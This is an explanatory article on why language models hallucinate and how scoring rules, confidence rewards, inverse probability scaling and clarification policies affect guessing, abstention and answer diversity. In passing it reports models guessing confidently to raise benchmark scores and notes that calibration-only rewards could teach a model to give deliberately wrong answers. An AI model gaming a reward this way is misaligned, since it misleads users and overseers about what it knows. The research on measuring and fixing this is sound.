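*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested how consistent and accurate leading chatbots are. Full Fact asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive topics. In a handful of cases, however, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

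A person who asks only once can't see this variation, so someone who got the wrong answer on Sunday couldn't know that the chatbot would get it right on Monday. The changes don't necessarily come from random sampling, since a chatbot's search results or underlying model can also change from day to day.

Full Fact also found that when rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied everywhere. In these cases the user's location is a hidden state. A chatbot that gives everyone the English rule is consistent but wrong for many users in Scotland, so asking it again the next day would not reveal the mistake.

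Anthropic's system cards show mixed progress. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less hallucination (the invention of false facts) than in Sonnet 4.6. But the card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Another Anthropic card compares Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, only about half of the extra answers were right.

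A model can also have the best overall score and still guess too often. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which rewards factual recall and penalizes invented facts, but only 15th at admitting ignorance rather than giving a wrong answer.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. On 100 questions, one model gives 70 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and declines 5. Another gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and declines 50. Their net scores, right answers minus wrong ones, are 45 and 30, so the model with more right answers scores higher. But when that model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 83% of the time instead of declining, compared with 17% for the other model.

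## Scoring that pays for stated confidence or for declining to answer

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers can make admitting doubt worthwhile by penalizing wrong answers or by rewarding accurate statements of confidence.

### Why guessing pays

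Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, and a blank scores 0. If every guess has some chance of being right, a model that always guesses therefore has a higher expected score than one with the same knowledge that sometimes says "I don't know". On the Georgia question, where 60% of users mean the US state and 40% the country, answering for the state has an expected score of 0.6, while asking which one the user means scores 0.

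The false answers start earlier, when the base model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the model would misjudge whether a statement is valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning could teach the model to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages this.

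"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), score "I don't know". Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

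Scoring by accuracy alone, meaning the share of all questions answered correctly, can favour the less reliable model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

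### A threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. The examiner picks a threshold t and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). The expected score for answering is

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For the Georgia question, q is 0.6 if the model answers for the state:

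| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | The state's figure |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | The state's figure |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | Either |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Choosing at random between answering and declining still never scores higher on average than the better of the two.

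The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent version in which errors carry no penalty and declining scores t. At t = 0.75, declining scores 0.75 and answering scores 0.6 on average, so declining is still the best reply.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Telling the model the penalty and building penalties into mainstream benchmarks is new. A model that knows the penalty can guess when wrong answers lose no points and decline to answer when they lose many. If the penalty is hidden, a model that does best under one penalty may do badly under another.

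Kalai and colleagues tested whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. They tried it on four leading models from late 2025:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with the check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
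|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy but raises the score when errors carry a penalty, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Announcing the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

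The check can't catch an ambiguous question that the model always reads the same way.

### Do models follow the threshold?

All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines how Gemma 27B, an open model, decides whether to answer or decline. When given no threshold, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. When given one, it put too little weight on its own confidence. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

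Smaller models respond even less to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of fine-tuning. At a threshold of t = 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more often, but the share of questions they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. One version gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

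A model can therefore decline often without weighing its chances of being right. At t = 0.5, the models with the extra line declined 93% of questions, although answering many more would have raised their scores. Moon showed this by having a separate program decide whether to release each answer. The program asked the model whether its answer was true, used labelled questions to convert the reply into an estimated chance of being right, and released the answer only if that estimate exceeded t. At t = 0.5, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At t = 0.75, the program had no clear advantage over the extra line.

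Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, the model answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. But in both trained versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, where it had been declining nearly all of them. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088.

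Using the penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning can also train a model to decline every question, as Moon notes, citing work by Che and colleagues. Suppose a model is right half the time early in training and the threshold is 0.75. Answering earns −1 on average, so the model learns to decline. Once all its sampled replies are "I don't know", they all earn 0, and because the rewards are identical, GRPO no longer changes the model, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

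### A reward for accurate confidence

People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If the model gives its confidence instead, each reader can decide whether it is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives

a − (c − a)²

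where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule: a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right.

An answer that is right with probability q has an expected reward of

q − [q(1−c)² + (1−q)c²]

Expanding the brackets gives q − 2qc + c², which equals (c−q)² + q − q². The expected reward is therefore

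q² − (c−q)²

Whatever the answer, the best confidence is c = q, and the expected reward is then q². Since q² rises with q, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. On the Georgia question, it should answer for the state and say 60%:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The state's figure | 60% | 0.36 |
| The state's figure | 100% | 0.20 |
| The country's figure | 40% | 0.16 |
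| A figure the model knows is wrong | 0% | 0 |
| The country's figure | 100% | −0.20 |

A model still earns the most under this reward by always giving the same answer. If it answered for the state 60% of the time and for the country 40% of the time, with the right confidence for each, it would earn only 0.28. But a reader can now tell from the stated confidence that the answer may be wrong.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, answering for the state and stating 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average, while giving an absurd figure and stating 0% confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers in this way.

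The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, adds ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1−c) for a wrong one. For the state's figure at 60% confidence, the expected total is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, so the absurd figure again scores higher. It does so whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight lowers that cut-off but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded scores avoids the problem if correctness has enough weight.

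This reward is closely related to the threshold test. Suppose an examiner draws t at random between 0 and 1 and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining. A model with confidence c answers when t is below c and declines otherwise. Its average score is

ac + (1−c²)/2 = ½ + ½[a − (c−a)²]

The expression in square brackets is Damani and colleagues' reward. Apart from the scale, training on it is the same as training on every threshold at once. As Moon notes, proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores. A developer who cares most about high-stakes uses could therefore design a rule that gives high thresholds more weight.

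### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. One version learned from 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer on incomplete evidence. Another version learned from mathematics problems. They tested each on its own subject and on five or six sets of questions from other areas:

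| Training | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, compared on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Base model, compared on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
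| Mathematics, with confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The confidence reward greatly reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the subject used for training. Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on other subjects. Even with the confidence reward, calibration error on those subjects was still 0.21 or more, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is often high in absolute terms.

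The very low ECE on HotpotQA overstates how well the model can spot its own mistakes, because saying "62%" after every answer would give an equally low ECE. Its AUROC was 69%, so its confidence was only moderately informative about individual answers. In mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the answers was better at picking out mistakes, with an AUROC of 78% compared with 67%.

Before stating its confidence, the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty. Without this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the instruction to write the analysis.

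The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other subjects. On the Georgia question, a model whose total is too high might give one user the answer "11 million, 80% sure" and another "4 million, 80% sure".

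In later tests by Ma and colleagues, however, this reward was one of the two that lowered accuracy. Their own method was 4.3% more accurate on average across five sets of mathematics problems. It also trains confidence partly on the share of right answers in a group of samples. If five of eight samples are right, the target is 62.5%, which is less noisy than the 0 or 1 from a single answer.

On an ambiguous question, this averaging may add nothing. If all eight samples give the state's population and the grader checks them against what one user meant, they are all right or all wrong. The model can learn to give a confidence of 60% only from many users who mean different things by the question.

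Training a model to state its confidence can also fail outright. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples of well-calibrated confidence, and two of the three resulting models gave 29% as their confidence after about 99% of answers.

### What "60%" does not tell the user

Suppose a user asks for Georgia's population and the model replies, "About 11 million, 60% sure," because it can't tell which Georgia they mean. The user only needs to say which one, but nothing in the reply suggests this. A model that only vaguely remembered the US state's population could give the same reply, and then the user should look the number up.

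The 60% figure is also correct only as an average over users. The answer is right for everyone who means the state and wrong for everyone who means the country, so no individual user faces a 60% chance. Each user already knows which place they mean, which is the information the model lacks.

A threshold does not solve this problem. At t = 0.75, the scoring favours "I don't know", although the model knows both populations.

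Neither proposal was meant to handle ambiguity. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues explicitly leaves out errors caused by something missing from the prompt, such as misunderstanding a question about phones from someone who meant landlines. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem treats all causes of uncertainty alike. Adding "because you may mean the country" to the reply would help the user but would not change the model's reward.

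### Labels and stakes

Like any verifiable reward, both kinds of scoring depend on the answer key. If the key for the Georgia question lists only the state's population, the model scores highest by giving that figure with 100% confidence. It will then be perfectly calibrated against the key, but its answer will be wrong for 40% of users.

Ordinary grading mistakes also distort confidence. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, an answer with a 95% chance of being right passes only 85.5% of the time, so a model facing a threshold of 0.9 should decline to give it. Simple graders often make such mistakes. In Moon's audit, a program that searched replies for the listed answers agreed with carefully checked labels 83.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a language model used as a grader.

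Labels from one set of questions may not suit another. When Moon's external program was trained on TriviaQA and then applied to PopQA, another set of factual questions, it released too many answers at t = 0.75 and scored worse than declining everything. The number of labels also matters. In a test with OLMo 3 at the same threshold, the program scored worse than always declining when it was trained on 100 labelled questions, and slightly better when it was trained on 200.

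The right threshold depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Someone playing a quiz may want the model's best guess about Georgia, while someone planning vaccine supplies needs to know that the guess could be wrong. A single threshold for everyone will serve one of them badly. If the model states its confidence instead, readers can choose their own threshold, provided they understand the number.

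### How readers interpret confidence

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly used AI chatbots. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so it didn't need checking again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

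The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase.

Despite this large difference in confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers only slightly higher than that of low-confidence answers (3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5). The type of indicator also made little difference, and its effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

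However, each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn how reliable the chatbot's confidence was. Calibrated confidence may be more useful to people who see many answers and learn which were right, as the players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game did.

Warren and colleagues found that people lost more trust after a wrong answer if the chatbot had shown high confidence. They suggest that indicators may be safer if they understate confidence. The squared-error reward barely discourages understatement, since saying 80% when the true chance is 90% lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

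They also recommend explaining what a confidence score means and where it comes from. In the experiment, participants felt best equipped to judge an answer when the chatbot showed its sources and added a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree". Participants rated this version 3.50 out of 5 for giving enough information, and rated a bubble that showed only high or low confidence 3.34. Showing the sources may account for part of that difference.

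## Prompts whose right answer is a distribution

A model asked many times to roll a die should give each number equally often. If it always replies "4", each reply is valid, but together they don't behave like die rolls. Requests to pick A 70% of the time, invent a name, or propose hypotheses that fit some data also call for answers that vary across requests. An ordinary reward scores one reply at a time, so a model that repeats one valid answer gets as much reward as one that varies its answers properly.

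### How well models choose at random

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four fine-tuned versions. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models slightly favoured 7, while the fine-tuned versions strongly favoured it and were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread on a standard statistical measure. Larger models did worse than smaller ones.

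When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the totals for each number evened out, partly because the fine-tuned versions avoided repeating numbers. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats. The base models' lists also most often contained three, while the fine-tuned versions' lists most often contained none.

Such habits are costly when an opponent can exploit them. West and Potts had the models play two games against a program that could read their probabilities. In hide-and-seek, for example, it searched wherever the model was most likely to hide. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter versions:

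| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, won | Rock-paper-scissors, lost | Hide-and-seek, won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Base model | 34% | 49% | 76% |
| Tulu, trained only on example responses | 26% | 48% | 53% |
| Tulu, with preference and reward training added | 22% | 56% | 33% |
| Llama Instruct | 17% | 67% | 31% |

Newer tests show similar results. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and all 15 were less uniform after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. When each distribution was sampled through 1,000 separate requests, ten of the models failed on all 15. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions.

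*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) gives a security example. An agent can inspect one of four servers, and an attacker who has watched its habits attacks the one it inspects least. If the agent picks each server with equal probability, 75% of attacks succeed, the lowest rate it can achieve. Gemini 3.5 Flash was told to do this but picked one server so rarely that 99.9% of attacks would succeed.

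Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier picks also helped. In Gu and colleagues' test, it then spread its choices fairly evenly over the ten digits, though it tended to jump away from its last pick.

### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. The model evidently took the probabilities into account, but it answered as if asked for the likelier option.

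Raising the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the model's token probabilities, can't fix this. On some targets, the probabilities of the model's top two options were so far apart that a 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the software allows at most 2.

GPT-4o correctly wrote 70% and 30% when asked for the probabilities themselves. This is a weak test, since the prompt already contained both numbers. A second experiment used distributions that the prompt did not give. The model answered 100 opinion-survey questions in the role of 100 different people, and on average 46% of the probability would have had to move to match the real answers. When the model instead estimated the distribution for each question, the figure fell to 22%. *Sample What You Say* (2026) proposes training models to draw from the distributions they state.

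### Reward training is not the only cause

Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2, an open model, through its training. The average distance from the target distributions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after imitation of example responses, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after verifiable-reward training. About 40% of the increase therefore came from imitation, before any training on reward. For Mistral 7B, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after fine-tuning that its developers describe as imitation only.

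Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning of answers varied in three branches of Olmo 3, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Branch | Change from imitation | Change from preference training | Change from reward training | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (imitates the reasoning of two models) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
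| Instruct (more varied examples) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | – | – | – | 93% |

A model that imitates a narrow teacher becomes narrow, because text prediction copies whatever distribution the examples have. But the 93% figure makes reward training look better than it is, because varied wrong answers also count as diversity. On grade-school mathematics, the RL-Zero models were right only 49–61% of the time, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers alone. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. In story writing, RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% of the time for the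 other two branches.

Imitation does not explain everything either. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models that had been told only to write or tell a story. Half the stories featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. One of the models was from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its fine-tuning data contained any of the 11 most typical words. The share of stories with these words rose from 3% in the examples for imitation to 8% in the preferred responses and 11% in the data for reward training.

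Hamilton and Mimno suspect that fine-tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the safest remaining stories, but they did not test this. A preference for familiar text, which *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites as a cause of mode collapse, doesn't easily explain the choice of a name that is rare both in novels and on the web.

### Dividing each reward by the answer's frequency

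Sinha and colleagues blame collapse on the factor p_i, which makes the model learn common answers faster. They propose cancelling it with *inverse probability scaling*, which divides the reward for each answer by that answer's current probability, so a rare right answer gets a larger reward than a common one.

The slope for an answer's logit is still its probability times its advantage. The scaled reward is r_i/p_i, where the p_i in the denominator counts as a constant when calculating the slope. The average scaled reward is

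Σ_k p_k × (r_k/p_k) = Σ_k r_k

Call this sum R. The logit then changes at the rate

p_i (r_i/p_i − R) = r_i − p_i R

This is zero when

p_i = r_i / Σ_k r_k

An answer more common than this becomes less likely, and a rarer one becomes more likely. Sinha and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to these values if no reward is negative and at least one is positive. For a die, each number earns 1 and R is 6, so each number's probability converges to 1/6. An invalid answer earns 0, so its probability goes to 0.

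The rate also equals R × (r_i/R − p_i). Apart from the factor R, this is the update a model gets when trained to predict text in which answer i appears with frequency r_i/R. The method thus makes reward training work like text prediction, with the rewards setting the frequencies.

In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate each probability from the group of answers that GRPO samples. Suppose eight rolls give 4 five times and 1, 2 and 6 once each. Each 4 has a scaled reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6, and each of the others has 8. The average is 4, so training makes 4 less likely and 1, 2 and 6 more likely. If all eight rolls are 4, the scaled rewards are equal and nothing changes, so the method can't bring back a number that never appears.

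Making probability proportional to reward is also not always right. If a grader accepts both A and B, the model learns a 50–50 split even when the user asked for 70–30. With a learned reward model, another problem is that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding ten points to every score leaves those differences unchanged, but it would turn a 60–40 split based on scores of 0.6 and 0.4 into an almost even one.

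### Grids, hypotheses and molecules

Sinha and colleagues first tried the method on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. With 16 regions in four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. On the grid where 35 paths led to one endpoint and 7 to the other, the agent trained with scaling reached both endpoints about equally often, but still used only some of the paths to each.

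In the puzzles with many valid solutions, the model had to propose cause-and-effect diagrams, block structures that matched a view from above, or logical formulas. The gain in coverage from scaling depended heavily on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and a minimum frequency, which stops very rare answers from receiving enormous rewards. Coverage on the diagrams ranged from 18% to 44%, compared with 16% for GRPO, and their main comparison uses the 44% result.

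They also searched for drug molecules, using software to score how well each one should bind to a coronavirus protein, how much it resembles a drug and whether chemists could make it. These are the average numbers of different molecules that passed a minimum score:

| Task | Minimum score | Existing method | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any way of making the molecule | 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
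| Any way of making the molecule | 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Only certain reactions allowed | 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| Only certain reactions allowed | 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

A program can compare and count the answers to all these tasks, but stories are harder. Sixteen stories about lighthouse keepers are sixteen different texts, so each has a frequency of 1/16 and the scaling has no effect. A developer would first have to decide which stories count as the same.

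### Training on known distributions

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models without rewards. Each prompt asks for one random number from a stated distribution, so the correct probability of every answer is known. They call this calibration fine-tuning, where "calibration" means matching the model's outputs to a target distribution rather than its confidence to its accuracy.

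Take a request for a random whole number from 1 to 12, and suppose each digit is one token. The *soft-target* version works as follows:

1. List the valid answers with their probabilities, here 1/12 each.
2. Add up the probabilities by first token. Four answers begin with "1" (1, 10, 11 and 12), so "1" gets 1/3, and each digit from 2 to 9 gets 1/12.
3. Do the same after each possible beginning. After "1", the model should stop or write 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4.
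4. Adjust the model to reduce the KL divergence between these targets and its own token probabilities.

The *hard-target* version draws a number from the distribution, say 12, and trains the model to write it. The next draw may be 5. Over many draws the average effect is similar, but each draw carries less information, so Baldelli and colleagues used about ten times as many updates.

They trained 12 models on 24 families of distributions. The models had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and had already been through ordinary fine-tuning. On 12 new families, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four, and both versions did about equally well.

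The gains carried over to some requests in ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues sent each model 102 requests such as naming a random city, 100 times each. They also used NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both good and different, and a set of short tests of general ability. These are results for four models before and after soft-target training:

| Model | Different answers per 100 | NoveltyBench score | General ability |
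|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11 → 49 | 3.4 → 4.1 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6 → 40 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36 → 73 | 3.8 → 2.2 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 → 19 | 3.4 → 3.1 | 0.48 → 0.46 |

Variety rose in 8 of the 12 models, and so did the NoveltyBench score. More variety can mean worse answers, as it did for GPT-OSS. The most consistent decline was in grade-school mathematics, perhaps because the training rewarded short answers without reasoning. Soft-target training also made seven models worse at producing usable multiple-choice questions.

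For a die roll, none of this is necessary, since a random number generator is exact and takes little compute. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gives models such a tool, which returns a number between 0 and 1 that the model must then map to an action. Calibration fine-tuning is more useful for requests like "name a city", where nobody has listed the valid answers or their probabilities.

### Are spread-out answers simply harder to learn?

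Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, describe a problem that arises without any reward training. The more tokens could plausibly come next, they argue, the harder it is to learn the right probabilities. They analyse a model's final layer when k tokens are equally likely and find four difficulties:

- **Storage:** the number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to its number of parameters divided by k.
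- **Representation:** the list of numbers that represents the context must have a length of at least 2k.
- **Speed:** late in training, the remaining error is roughly proportional to k, so a six-way choice has about six times the error of a certain outcome.
- **Noise:** each training example shows only one of the k tokens, which keeps disturbing the balance between them. The resulting error is proportional to (k−1)/k, which is zero when only one token can follow.

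They tested this on a small model trained on artificial text with known word probabilities. Among equally common contexts, the model made larger errors in those with more possible next words. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed the same pattern before any fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker because its errors were measured against the 13-billion-parameter version, which makes errors of its own.

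The curse may explain why base models are imperfect at random sampling, but it explains little of the narrowing. In the test with known probabilities, the model gave too much probability to words that should never follow, which made its output more varied than the true distribution. Noise can push one valid token above another, but it would do so haphazardly, so it would not lead many separately trained models to prefer 7.

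In the OLMo-2 figures from Jang and colleagues, the base model's error was 0.236 and rose to 0.442 with fine-tuning. Even if the curse caused all of the base model's error, that would be only about half of the final error. Zucchet and colleagues expect fine-tuning on unfamiliar distributions to suffer from the curse as well. But Baldelli and colleagues greatly improved existing models by training a small set of added weights, usually for under 20 minutes, so a lack of capacity was probably not the main obstacle.

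### The remedies applied to Georgia

If each user rewards only the figure they wanted, the state's population gets an average reward of 0.6 and the country's gets 0.4, and inverse probability scaling leads to a 60–40 split. The model would always give the state's figure if the answer key listed only that one, and would split evenly if the key accepted both. Calibration fine-tuning could also teach the 60–40 split, but the developer would have to know the shares and supply them as the target.

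Either way, replies vary across users again, but no user learns that the question was ambiguous, and fewer get the figure they wanted. Even if the options include a reply with both figures, worth 0.9 to every user, scaling would give it only 47% of the time. The average reward would then be 0.70, compared with 0.9 for always giving that reply.

Someone who asks for a die roll will accept any number if the choice is fair, but someone who asks about Georgia wants one particular figure. A developer who uses either remedy needs to separate these two kinds of prompt, because training that improves the die roll can make the factual answer worse.

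## Giving several answers or asking what was meant

A model that gives a single figure for Georgia's population gives at least 40% of its users the wrong one, however it chooses the figure. It can avoid this by replying "About 11 million for the US state, about 4 million for the country" or by asking "Which Georgia do you mean?" Either reply can get every user the right figure, but the first is longer and the second takes an extra turn.

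### Guessing, listing and asking

Suppose the right figure is worth 1 to a user, and the time and effort of answering a question reduce that value by c. If the user replies clearly and the model then answers correctly, asking is worth 1 − c. Always answering for the state is worth 0.6 on average, so asking is better when c is below 0.4. In general, if a share q of users intend the most common meaning, asking is better when c is below 1 − q.

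Some users will ignore the question or answer it vaguely. If only a share s reply usefully, and the model gives everyone else the state's figure, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.4s − c, where c is the penalty for asking. With s = 0.5, asking is better than giving everyone the state's figure only if c is below 0.2.

Giving both figures with labels is worth 1 minus a penalty for the extra reading. If that penalty is 0.1, giving both is better than asking whenever c, the penalty for asking, is above 0.1. As before, choosing at random between the options gains nothing.

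Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put all three options under one reward:

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt tells the model the values of α and β. Suppose the second figure adds ten words. Leaving out the words that every answer needs, the expected rewards for Georgia are:

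| Cost of a question, α | Cost of a word, β | State's figure | Both figures | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 90 | 95 | Ask |
| 20 | 1 | 60 | 90 | 80 | Both figures |
| 50 | 5 | 60 | 50 | 50 | State's figure |

For example, β should be high when replies are played over a loudspeaker, because long ones are a nuisance. Berant and colleagues found that trained models adapted to the stated penalties, including ones they had not seen in training, while models given only instructions did not, even when they reasoned about the penalties first.

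Berant and colleagues have the model imitate its best conversations. In the first row of the table, a lucky guess earns 100 and a conversation with a question earns 95, so imitating the highest-scoring conversations would teach the model to guess, although guessing earns only 60 on average. To avoid this, they average the reward for each sequence of actions over all the possible meanings before picking the conversations to imitate.

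### A reward for a set of answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give K different answers in one reply. The reward is the number of answers that appear in the answer key, or zero if the reply repeats an answer. With K = 2, a model that always gives both Georgia figures earns 1, whichever figure the user wanted. Two independent samples earn at most 0.76, because they are often the same. The best policy for giving a set of answers is therefore deterministic and still covers both meanings.

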